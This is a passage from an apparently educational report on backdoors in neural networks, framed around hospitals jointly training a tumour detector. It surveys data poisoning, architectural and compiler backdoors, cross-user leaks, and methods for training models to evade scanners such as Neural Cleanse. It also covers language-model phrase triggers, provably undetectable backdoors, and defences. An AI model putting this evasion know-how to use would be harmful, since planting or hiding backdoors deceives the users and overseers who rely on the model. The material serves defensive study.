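3. **Feed in the best match.** The model trains on the genuine batch whose gradient is closest to the poisoned one.

Three to five of these batches were usually enough. The table shows how often the trigger then produced the attacker's answer at three batch sizes. The rate was about 10% without an attack and over 99% with poisoned images.

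| Trigger | Attack code can read the model | Attack code uses a stand-in model |
|---|---|---|
| Flag-like pattern over the whole image | 69–91% | 49–68% |
| Nine white lines | 22–34% | 16–18% |

The attack works well only with a conspicuous trigger, and the results varied a lot with the answer the attacker wanted the model to give. The backdoor version also repeats some images and skips others, so the hospitals could block it by checking that every scan appears exactly once per pass through the data.

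Shumailov and colleagues point out that the attack could be in the operating system, the storage software or even the disk, where someone reviewing the training script wouldn't look. But the attack code has to compute gradients on the scans, which a cloud company can't do if it holds only encrypted scans. The hospitals should therefore worry most about code inside the enclave, such as a data-loading library.

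The paper recommends that developers be able to show where the randomness behind the order came from. Each hospital could choose a secret random number and publish its hash. Once all three hashes are published, the hospitals would reveal their numbers and combine them into a seed that fixes the shuffle and the other random numbers used in training. No single party could then choose the order or those other numbers, in which Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a supplier can hide a backdoor.

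### Starting weights

If the start-up begins from a published model, a hash confirms that the hospitals all have the same weights file, but not that the file is free of backdoors. The script may not make it obvious that training starts from published weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) notes that popular libraries such as Keras start from someone else's trained weights by default.

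How long a backdoor in published weights survives further training can depend on how the attacker planted it. In one experiment, an attacker publishes a model that recognises German traffic signs, and a user trains it further on a much smaller set of Belgian ones. The backdoor faded slowly when the attacker had planted it with mislabelled pictures, but disappeared after a single pass through the Belgian pictures when the attacker had edited the weights directly.

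This is only mildly reassuring, because neither attacker tried to make the backdoor last. Guo and colleagues tried to make theirs last by putting it in the parts of the model that later training changes least, and it survived.

The hospitals can avoid any backdoor in the starting weights by training from random weights instead. The resulting model would be less accurate, because they have so few scans.

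### The structure of the network

Even training from scratch doesn't remove a backdoor in the network's structure. Bober-Irizar and colleagues built one by changing a single pooling layer, which shrinks the image data to a fixed size late in the network. They gave this layer an extra connection straight from the original image. In the simplest version, the layer takes each pixel's brightness p, from −1 for black to 1 for white, and computes

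(e^p − 1)^10

A white pixel gives about 224, while a pixel halfway between grey and white gives about 0.013. The layer then takes the smallest value in each 3 × 3 block, so only a block of nine white pixels produces a large number, and adds the result to its normal output. On most images it adds almost nothing, and training proceeds normally. When an image contains an all-white block, the large number outweighs what the rest of the network computes. A better version responds only to white and black pixels close together, as in a checkerboard, so that an ordinary white patch doesn't trigger it.

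None of this arithmetic uses weights that training can change. The researchers wiped the weights of their backdoored networks and retrained the networks honestly to recognise the faces of twelve celebrities. Two backdoors stored in weights stopped working. The structural backdoor's trigger still cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of guessing, and in the printed examples the network identified everyone as Will Smith.

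The attacker couldn't choose Will Smith in advance, because the altered layer treats all the possible answers alike. This limitation matters less for a tumour detector, which has only two answers. The start-up could test its own copy to find out which one the trigger produces.

Later architectural backdoors are stronger. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes work by Langford and colleagues in which a structural backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time after retraining from scratch, while an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 2%. In a user study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added part.

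Reviewers can look for a path from the input to the output with no trainable weights on it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that a backdoor built into a network's architecture needs such a path, since otherwise training can learn to cancel it. Many networks without backdoors also contain shortcuts between layers, so a reviewer would have to work out what each one is for. This is harder for networks designed by automatic search, because their wiring is irregular anyway. When the researchers used such a search to look for backdoored structures, though, the effects were too small to matter.

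It isn't clear whether anyone has used such a backdoor outside a laboratory. Childress and colleagues mention a public model file called *SoccerTwos* that a commercial scanner labels as containing one, but nobody has publicly shown that it can be triggered.

### Leaks between clinics

A network's structure can also leak data after training. Suppose the start-up runs the finished detector as an online service and, to save money, processes several clinics' scans in one batch. Each clinic's answer should depend only on its own scan. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) modified language models by adding a few operations that copy data from one user's place in the batch to another's.

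In one example, a user who starts a request with "@@get" receives another user's answer. A second command replaces the other user's answer with one the attacker chose. Both work every time because they only copy memory. A third method, which shifts the model's internal values, is less reliable, but with the best placement it made three models repeat a user's question in the answer in 88% to 100% of tests. An enclave wouldn't prevent any of this, since the leak happens inside it.

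The hospitals don't have to rely on a reviewer to spot this kind of backdoor. Küchler and colleagues wrote a checker that can prove a network keeps users' data separate. It numbers the users and follows every value through the network, recording the lowest and highest user number that could have influenced it. If an output's lowest and highest numbers are both 3, it depends only on user 3. If they are 3 and 7, the network has mixed users' data.

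They ran it on 1,680 public model files. It proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269. The other 1,050 got neither verdict. The leaks appear accidental and might be hard to exploit. They all came from a standard operation that compresses numbers using the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. Each proof covers only one set of input sizes, so the start-up would need a separate proof for each set it uses. The proofs also assume the compiler translates the network faithfully.

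### The compiler

A machine learning compiler turns a trained model into fast code for a particular chip. The start-up would probably run one after the hospitals finished training, to get the detector onto clinics' machines. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a widely used compiler, so that it adds a backdoor to any model it compiles, even if the data, training code, weights and network structure are all clean.

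For images, the trigger is a patch of 10 × 10 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, and the attacker sets each of the 300 values to a base level or one step away from it. People can't see the difference, and the pattern works like a 300-bit password, so nobody will find it by testing. For text, the trigger is a particular sequence of gaps between uses of the word "and". The researchers searched Wikipedia for their sequence and found no matches.

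The backdoor worked every time and didn't change the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. In one compiled language model, it added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. A digital signature on the compiled file wouldn't help, because it confirms only who supplied the file, not what their compiler did to it.

Clifford and colleagues trace the problem back to Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Thompson described a compiler that adds a secret password to the login program when compiling it. The compiler also recognises its own source code and adds both tricks to any new compiler it builds from that source. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the source, so reading it reveals nothing, but compiling it with the existing compiler reproduces the backdoor. Matching hashes wouldn't reveal the backdoor if all three hospitals built with that compiler.

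David A. Wheeler worked out a reply, which he called *diverse double-compiling*. It needs a second compiler from an unrelated source:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result should behave as the source says, although its bits will differ from the suspect's.
2. Use that result to compile the same source again.
3. Have the suspect compile its own source, and compare the two outputs. If the builds are reproducible, they should match bit for bit.

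Thompson's trick would survive this check only if the second compiler contained it too. The check shows that a compiler matches its source, but somebody still has to read the source. An attacker could add ImpNet to the source openly, as part of an update that supports a new chip. Clifford and colleagues think only a line-by-line reading would catch it, because automatic tools are designed to find programming errors and ImpNet doesn't contain any.

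The researchers advise against using several compilers on different layers of one model as a substitute, because an attacker who controlled only the first layer's compiler could still do a lot of damage.

### Honest compilers

A compiler that nobody has tampered with can also activate a backdoor. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Compilers reorder sums to make models faster. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that this changed a model's outputs by around a millionth or less, and didn't change any of the predictions they checked.

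They then built models that amplify these differences. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After an official, unmodified compiler compiled the models, the trigger worked essentially every time, and predictions on clean images stayed the same. Further training weakened the backdoor but didn't quite remove it. In three models, the success rate fell from 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with about 10%, 10% and 1% by chance.

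Chen and colleagues also looked for such triggers in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found them in 31. They started from images that they had adjusted until the model's top two answers were almost tied, so that a tiny rounding difference could change the result. These triggers would be of little use to an attacker who wanted a particular wrong answer on an ordinary scan.

The deliberate attack means that testing the model before compilation isn't enough. The hospitals should test the compiled file and publish its hash, so clinics can check that they are running the same file.

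### Scans from another hospital

Hayes and Ohrimenko (2018), in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, assume that the parties have reviewed the code for backdoors and that an enclave runs it faithfully, as in the hospitals' protocol, but that one party contributes bad data.

Their example is a group of banks that train a joint model to assess mortgage applications. A dishonest bank changes some of its own records so that the model links a customer's gender or race with rejection. The other banks then turn those customers away, and the dishonest bank can take them on. The trigger already occurs in ordinary applications, so nobody has to add it later, as with the film reviews that named Ed Wood.

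The experiments divided each dataset among ten parties and contaminated 5% of all the training records. That is half of what one party contributed.

| Link the attacker planted | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|
| People recorded as Black → low education | 0% | 22% |
| Single men → default on credit card payments | 11% | 23% |
| Posts containing "Computer" → baseball | 0% | 37% |
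| Posts containing "BMW" → baseball | 0% | 38% |

(The figures are the share of matching test records that the model gave the attacker's label. For the single men, some of those predictions may have been right.)

The joint model was still more accurate than one that a party could train alone, so the victims had good reason to accept it. Hayes and Ohrimenko tried several simple checks, such as measuring the accuracy for each label, comparing the parties' data statistically, and leaving out one party at a time. None was reliable enough as a general defence.

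Adding a second model worked better. It tries to predict which party a record came from, using the main model's answers. Training rewards the main model for preventing this, so it learns to ignore patterns that only one party's data contains. This greatly reduced the contamination, even when the attacker controlled seven of the ten parties. When the researchers gave each party people from different occupations, the defence lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

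The hospitals should be more careful with this defence than the banks. If only one hospital treats a rare kind of tumour, that tumour is also a pattern in one party's data, and the defence might teach the detector to ignore it. This seems quite likely with three hospitals instead of ten.

Hayes and Ohrimenko's attacker mislabels records, which a radiologist could in principle discover by checking a sample. A *clean-label* attack avoids mislabelling by adding the trigger only to examples whose labels are already correct. A dishonest hospital could put a faint pattern on some of its healthy scans, all correctly marked "no tumour", and hope that the model learns to associate the pattern with health. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) shows that a data supplier with access only to examples of the answer it wants can make this attack effective by carefully choosing which ones to alter.

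Backdoor attacks that poison training data used to need more poisoned examples or a lot of computing to design the trigger. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a trigger made from a fixed formula that works even when the attacker poisons only a small share of the data. The attacker doesn't need to see the other training data or train a model first, so a hospital could use it without a machine learning team.

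The same danger applies if the start-up adds artificial scans because it has too few real ones. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) poisons generated images in this way. The hospitals would have to treat the program that makes the scans as another contributor.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Encryption makes this harder to police, because no hospital can look at the others' scans. Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018), in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, designed a system that keeps the data private but lets participants trace a bad example to whoever supplied it. After training, an enclave stores four things about each example:

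- a *fingerprint*, which is the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces for it
- its label
- the participant who supplied it
- a hash of the example itself

Say a clinic discovers that the detector missed an obvious tumour. It runs the scan through the model again to get the scan's fingerprint, and CalTrain finds the training scans with the same answer and the most similar fingerprints. The hospitals that supplied those scans then have to hand them over, and the hashes show whether they are the originals.

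The researchers tested this on a face-recognition model with a known backdoor, which identifies anyone wearing the trigger as the actor A.J. Buckley. For a triggered photo of Ridley Scott, all the nearest training examples were poisoned. For a triggered photo of Eleanor Tomlinson, the nearest nine included three pictures of women labelled as Buckley, apparently by mistake. The researchers went through all 1,000 pictures under his name in the original dataset. Only 49.7% showed him, 24.3% were clearly wrong, and the links to the rest no longer worked.

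CalTrain can therefore catch careless hospitals as well as dishonest ones. But it helps only after the model has given a wrong answer and somebody has noticed, which for a missed tumour could be months later. It also works only if the suspected hospital cooperates. The hospitals could require this in their contract and agree that any hospital that refuses or has lost the scans is held responsible.

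### What to agree on before training

In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) write that a client who outsources training specifies the data, the training procedure, the network and the settings, and may also choose the starting weights. They add that data order, random changes to the examples, hardware and compilers can all make two honest runs come out differently. The hospitals should settle all of these before they release a key.

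| Input | What to fix | What to hash | What to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch order and other random choices | A seed made from all three hospitals' numbers; each scan used once per pass | The seed and the shuffling code | The data loader, including the library code it calls |
| Starting weights | Random weights from the agreed seed, or one named file | The weights file | Who trained it and on what data, since nobody can read the weights |
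| Network structure | Every layer and connection | The model definition and any exported copy | Paths that bypass the trainable layers; operations that mix users in a batch |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, number of passes | The settings file | Anything the program can read after it starts |
| Compilers and libraries | Exact versions, options and type of chip | The compiler, the libraries and the compiled model | The compiler's source and how it was built; the behaviour of the compiled model |
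| Each hospital's data | The list of scans and diagnoses | Every scan, with its diagnosis and supplier | A sample of diagnoses, and unusual marks on correctly labelled scans |
| Altered or artificial scans | The program that makes them and its random seed | The program, its weights and its output | The same checks as for a hospital's own scans |

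## Can participants rely on testing the finished model?

The hospitals have a long list of things to check before training, and most of the checks need a specialist. The hospitals might prefer to let the start-up train the model however it likes and then scan the result for backdoors. A backdoor has to end up in the finished model whether it comes from the loss function, the starting weights or the compiler, so one good scan of the compiled file could replace all the separate checks. The start-up could keep its code secret, and one scanning firm could serve hundreds of clients.

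IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, took this approach in its TrojAI programme. From its start in 2020, the programme concentrated on scanning models after training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that organisations often get models from outside suppliers and can see little or nothing of how the suppliers trained them.

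A backdoor scan wouldn't find patients' records in the weights, so the hospitals would still have to guard against leaks in some other way.

### How a scanner looks for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, is one of the most studied scanners. It assumes that a backdoor makes one answer easier to trigger. Making a clean object recogniser answer "hen" for every photo usually takes a large patch, but a patch of a few pixels is enough if the model has a "hen" backdoor.

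The scanner needs the model and a small set of correctly labelled images. For each possible answer y\*, it searches for a patch that forces the model to give that answer. The patch has a pattern p and a mask w, which gives each pixel a value from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (replace it completely):

x′ = (1 − w)·x + w·p

The search leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts w and p to minimise

‖w‖₁ + L(θ(x′), y\*)

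The first term adds up the values in the mask, so it measures the size of the patch. The second term is small when the model outputs y\*.

Neural Cleanse then checks whether any answer needs an unusually small patch. Suppose a model has seven possible answers, and the search finds patches of 20, 88, 94, 97, 100, 104 and 109 pixels. The median is 97, and the patches' median distance from it is 7. Multiplying that distance by 1.48 gives 10.4, an estimate of the standard deviation that a single outlier barely affects. The 20-pixel patch is 77 pixels below the median, so its *anomaly index* is 77 / 10.4 = 7.4. The scanner flags anything above 2, and the other six patches all score below 1.2.

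This test can't work on the hospitals' detector, which has only two answers. The median of two patch sizes is halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and get an index of about 0.67, however small one of them is. The hospitals would have to compare the patch sizes with those from honestly trained tumour detectors, which they don't have.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that scanners like Neural Cleanse can detect only triggers that someone adds to the input and that work on any image. These scanners would miss a backdoor that responds to a real object in the scene or, in text, to a name such as Ed Wood.

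### Training a model to pass

An attacker who expects the model to be scanned with Neural Cleanse can use the blind attack's optional third loss to evade it. During training, the attack code runs the same search as Neural Cleanse to find a patch that pushes the model towards the attacker's answer. It then puts the patch on the training images and trains the model to give the correct answer anyway, so the model learns to ignore small patches other than the attacker's trigger.

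Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this on an object recogniser with a "hen" backdoor. Neural Cleanse clearly identified the trigger when the model was trained without the third loss. Adding that loss made the smallest patch the scanner could find larger than the one for a model trained without the backdoor. The backdoor still worked 99.94% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary photos was 68.2%, compared with 69.1% for the model without it. They also evaded SentiNet, which looks for a region of the image that determines the model's answer wherever it appears, with a 0.3-point drop in accuracy.

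The attacker has to guess which scanner the hospitals will use, so keeping the choice secret would help. Evading the scanner also makes the training code more suspicious, because an ordinary loss function does not need to search for patches. But the hospitals would notice this only if somebody read the code.

Jia and colleagues found a simpler trick that needs no such search: a dishonest trainer can use a lower learning rate for the backdoored examples than for the clean ones. When the lower rate was a hundredth of the clean one, half of the backdoored models scored below 2 on Neural Cleanse's index and passed. The start-up could probably get a similar effect by giving the backdoor loss a small coefficient. The trick makes the backdoor less reliable. The researchers propose having several servers repeat parts of the training, to check the training run instead of the finished model.

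### What TrojAI found

TrojAI's teams submitted scanners, and the organisers tested them on models the teams had not seen. Two approaches did best. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the weights, usually after learning from a collection of clean and backdoored models. It is fast but works less well as models grow. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, as Neural Cleanse does. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition.

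The report measures scanners by *ROC-AUC*, the chance that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect scanner scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 round on language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, the best scanners from four teams all scored 1.0. The organisers then tried the same scanners on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. Scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

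In an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text, weaker triggers lowered the median score only slightly, by less than 0.05. The language-model result is still worrying, because a backdoor doesn't have to work every time to be useful. If it failed once, a customer who had bought the dishonest supplier's "profile-cleaning" service could apply to the bank again.

Scanners also tended to overfit to the models in each round. Many worked on a new architecture but were very sensitive to changes in the learning rate or the number of training passes. The hospitals' detector would come from code that nobody had used before, so there would be no similar models to tune a scanner on. One of the more successful methods for this situation is to train several "student" models to copy the suspect one and look for discrepancies between them.

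False alarms were a persistent problem. An honestly trained model can learn a shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and the shortcut can look just like a planted trigger. Such an alarm could still be useful to the hospitals, who would want to know if the detector had learned to rely on a label that one hospital's machine prints on its scans, even if nobody had planted that shortcut.

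### Scanning language models

The trigger for a backdoor in a language model can be a phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that correctly names the capital of Peru even when the user suggests Quito, but agrees with the user if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". Searching for such a phrase is harder than searching for a patch, because there are far more possible texts to try and the trigger can also be a topic or a tone. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, though their programme didn't cover models with more than about seven billion weights.

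Several newer scanners are designed for language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a useful scanner can't assume anything about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Microsoft says its scanner uses three measurable signals and has a low false positive rate (The Hacker News, 2026). The scanner looks for candidate triggers by having the model generate text without a prompt, because models often reproduce parts of their training data, including poisoned examples.

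*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to that trigger. The test didn't cover the rest of Microsoft's scanner, but it suggests that a fixed phrase is much easier to recover than a topic.

A scanner can detect a backdoor without finding the attacker's own trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a search that mostly found gibberish unrelated to the original triggers. On 712 harmful questions, the gibberish had an average success rate less than five percentage points below that of the original triggers. But the search looks for text that makes the model give harmful answers, so somebody has to define "harmful" beforehand. A reply telling a patient that their medical scan is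 clear would pass as harmless unless the scanner had the diagnosis to check it against.

*BackFlush* (2026) instead tries to add a new backdoor to the suspect model. A model that already has a backdoor learns a new one more easily, so its loss starts lower than a clean model's. On a model with about a billion weights, the gap was similar whether the model had one backdoor or nine. The hospitals would again need a clean model for comparison. For the model that drafts patient letters, they could try the published model it started from, if they trusted that model.

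Clinics could also watch for triggered inputs while using the model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested this on a language model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that examine its internal values. Those detectors got worse, while the paper's method scored between 0.987 and 0.992 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. Such monitoring could stop a triggered request from doing harm, but it has to run as long as anyone uses the model.

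### A backdoor that no query can find

All these results concern particular scanners, so a better one might detect backdoors that these missed. But in 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable by any practical scanner.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first trains the model and produces a secret key, and the second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model's answer changes. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

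Whether a backdoor is undetectable depends on what the tester can see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes *black-box* testers, who can only submit inputs and read the answers, and *white-box* testers, who also have the training data and every weight.

The black-box construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key signs messages and a public key checks the signatures. The start-up would build a signature check into the tumour detector, next to the honest network. The check treats the lowest-order bits of a scan's pixels as a possible signature on the rest of the scan. In an ordinary scan the signature is invalid, so the detector returns the network's answer. To trigger the backdoor, the start-up signs a scan and writes the signature into those bits, a change nobody can see. The check then replaces the network's answer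 with the start-up's.

The backdoored and honest models can disagree only on a scan with a valid signature. Finding such a scan without the secret key would therefore mean forging a signature, which a secure scheme makes infeasible. The construction assumes only the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It works for any model. Even someone who has seen many triggered scans can't make a new one without the key.

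However, the hospitals have the weights, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that the signature check is easy to find by inspecting them. Even without the secret key, a reviewer could see that a tumour detector was checking signatures, which would be suspicious. If nobody inspected the weights, further training might not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes its weights.

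### A backdoor in the random numbers

Their white-box construction stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to *random Fourier features*, a simple kind of model with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The trainer draws each vector gᵢ from a normal distribution and each offset bᵢ at random, then trains only the output weights wᵢ. The sign of the total gives the answer, for example plus for "approve the loan" and minus for "reject".

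A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector k, then draws the gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is always close to a whole number plus a half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), adding k to any input reverses the sign of every cosine, and so reverses the sign of the total and the answer.

The vectors still look like ordinary random draws unless someone measures them in the direction of k. In a space with many dimensions, finding that direction is a version of the *continuous learning with errors* problem, or CLWE. A solver gets many pairs (y, z), where y is a normal random vector. Either every z is a random number between 0 and 1, or every z is

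z = γ(y·s) + e mod 1

for a secret direction s, a fixed scale γ and a little noise e. ("Mod 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point.) The solver has to determine which is the case. A test that could spot the backdoored vectors would also solve this problem. Bruna, Regev and colleagues showed in 2021 that CLWE is at least as hard as finding fairly short vectors in any *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on that being hard.

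Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another one-layer network, based on a different problem called sparse PCA.

In both constructions, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so a hospital that repeated the training with those numbers would get the same backdoored model. The participants therefore have to control the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, provided at least one server is honest.

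The hospitals could also generate the weights from the seed they make together to fix the order of the scans. But the start-up's code would do this, and dishonest code could turn even a random seed into vectors with a hidden k. The hospitals should require a standard random number generator, have somebody read the code that uses it, and agree on that code before anyone reveals their part of the seed. Inspecting the finished model can't replace that review, because the model would look the same whether or not the code was honest.

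### Deeper networks

The 2022 white-box constructions cover networks with a single hidden layer. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to deeper networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of normal random numbers, which training never changes. It shrinks n input values to a much smaller number m.
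- The remaining layers neither stretch nor squash distances too much. The distortion β measures how unevenly they do so.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the pixel values in an ordinary image file.

According to their main theorem, a dishonest trainer can alter any efficient training algorithm for such networks so that it also produces a secret vector z, whose entries are all 1 or −1. For any input x, the inputs x and x + z then give almost the same output. The *strength* of the backdoor is how much closer together the trainer can bring two outputs than any efficient outsider can. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is at least

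2^(n/m) / (√(nm)·β)

and no test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one with an advantage greater than about √(m/n).

If a scan has a million pixels and the first layer shrinks it to 1,000 numbers, √(m/n) is about 0.03 and 2^(n/m) has more than 300 digits. The limit of 0.03 applies even to a tester with unlimited computing power, which is why the backdoor is *statistically* undetectable. A simple test that adds up the squares of the first layer's weights comes close to this limit, because the total tends to be slightly smaller in a backdoored model. The hospitals would learn almost nothing about a single model from this test.

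To plant the backdoor, the trainer chooses z and then draws each row of A from the normal distribution, keeping only rows whose product with z is nearly zero. Then A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax, and the later layers can't enlarge the difference much. This procedure slightly favours matrices that have many vectors z with Az ≈ 0. But when m is much smaller than n, almost all random matrices have about the same number of these vectors, so the result is very close to an honest draw. Even a tester who found a suitable z by trying every possibility couldn't prove that the trainer had planted a backdoor, because honestly drawn matrices have such vectors too.

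This backdoor is harder to detect than the 2022 ones, but the trainer can do less with it. It makes the model give similar outputs for different inputs, and the trainer can't use it to turn "tumour" into "no tumour" on a chosen scan. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that it could still cause false positives or false negatives in sensitive systems. The theorem also doesn't cover an ordinary tumour detector, because narrowing the output to two answers violates the condition on the later layers. For the same reason, their demonstration on small pictures of clothing uses, instead of a classifier, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers. A simple classifier trained on those numbers was about 89% accurate.

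### Do the cryptographic assumptions hold?

The security of the deep-network backdoor depends on the hardness of a problem about random matrices. Given a random matrix A, no efficient algorithm should be able to find a nonzero vector x of small whole numbers that makes every entry of Ax smaller than 1/m^ε, where ε is any fixed positive number. Like the hardness of CLWE, this follows if lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

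No cryptanalysis published in 2026 appears to have broken these lattice problems. In September, *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* still treated CLWE as hard. A break would remove the proof that these backdoors stay hidden and would also endanger encryption built on the same problems.

The assumptions are about what happens as sizes grow, so they don't determine how large a real model must be. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore ran known algorithms on small matrices. LLL, a standard lattice algorithm, can recover z if the trainer makes Az too close to zero, but it failed at more moderate settings on matrices with up to 50 columns. On matrices with 100 columns, three other methods found vectors x for which the size of Ax was between 0.03 and 0.36, compared with less than a billionth for the planted vector.

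Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out a weakness in the 2022 CLWE backdoor. An outsider without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the secret vector k. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage over other attackers. A bank using such a model would be at risk even if the supplier were honest.

### How much the theorems cover

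Most models in use don't meet the assumptions of these theorems. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 white-box proofs need weights drawn from a known random distribution, which defines what an honest model looks like. Ordinary training produces weights whose distribution isn't known. The paper adapts the sparse PCA construction to already trained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also targets modern classifiers, but its evidence that the backdoor stays hidden comes from tests against several defences.

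Other researchers have hidden backdoors in a much wider class of networks using *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it does its job. This method is far too slow to use in practice. Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the networks without backdoors in that work have to contain scrambled circuits, which would be unusual in a network for detecting tumours.

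The theorems therefore don't show that the start-up could put an undetectable backdoor in the hospitals' detector. But they do mean that no scanning firm can honestly promise to find every backdoor in every model. When a scanner finds nothing, the hospitals learn only that the model has no backdoor of the types that scanner can detect.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that one can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands without first checking for germs, a comparison they credit to Or Zamir.

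Their method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 3 + 5 indirectly, the method picks a random number below 1,000, say 4, and uses P to compute 3 + 4 = 7, then 5 − 4 = 1, then 7 + 1 = 8. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives 8. A wrong answer planted at 3 + 5 does almost no harm, because the method uses P to compute 3 + 5 only when the random number is 0 or 5.

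For a machine learning model, the method replaces a possibly tampered input with several random ones. Each looks like an ordinary input, so the model probably answers it correctly, and a formula combines the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs. They also give a method that cleans a whole model when the correct answers follow certain simple yes-or-no rules, such as a shallow decision tree. Neither method needs access to the weights or assumes anything about how the attacker built the backdoor.

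A bank might be able to use this if its loan decisions came close to a weighted sum of income, debts and savings. The hospitals probably couldn't, because nobody knows a formula for using the model's answers about random other scans to work out whether one patient has a tumour.

*Randomised smoothing*, which needs no such formula, adds random noise to several copies of a scan and combines the model's answers. The 2022 paper proved that this can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers it. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger, and more noise also makes small tumours harder to detect. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker who targets a particular input can corrupt the model's answers for all nearby inputs, so averaging over them also gives the wrong answer.

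Other methods change the model itself. *BackFlush* reports cutting the success rate of several kinds of trigger in language models from 95–99% to below 1%, while the models still wrote normally. Reese and colleagues tested many such methods and say defenders can't be certain that a treated model is completely clean. The *BackFlush* experiments used known triggers, which made it possible to measure how often each one still worked. The hospitals couldn't do the same because they wouldn't know what trigger to test.

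## Can malicious training code be found by reading or analysing it?

A well-made backdoor can be impossible to find in the finished model, but the code that plants it has to contain the instructions for doing so. Some lines in the start-up's files put the mark on the scans or copy patients' records into the weights. Anyone who reads and understands those lines will catch the attack, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that code inspection can find their own backdoor. Code review is the only part of the hospitals' agreement that stops them from releasing their scans to malicious code, so the agreement's protection depends on how often reviewers notice such lines.

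### Experiments on reviewers

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 volunteers, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that registered users on a website. The researchers had planted two well-known flaws in the code. It wrote the user's email address and password to a log file after a database error, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a hash function with known weaknesses. Some volunteers got no special instructions, and the rest were told to look for security problems, with or without a checklist.

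| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the weak hash |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this code | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

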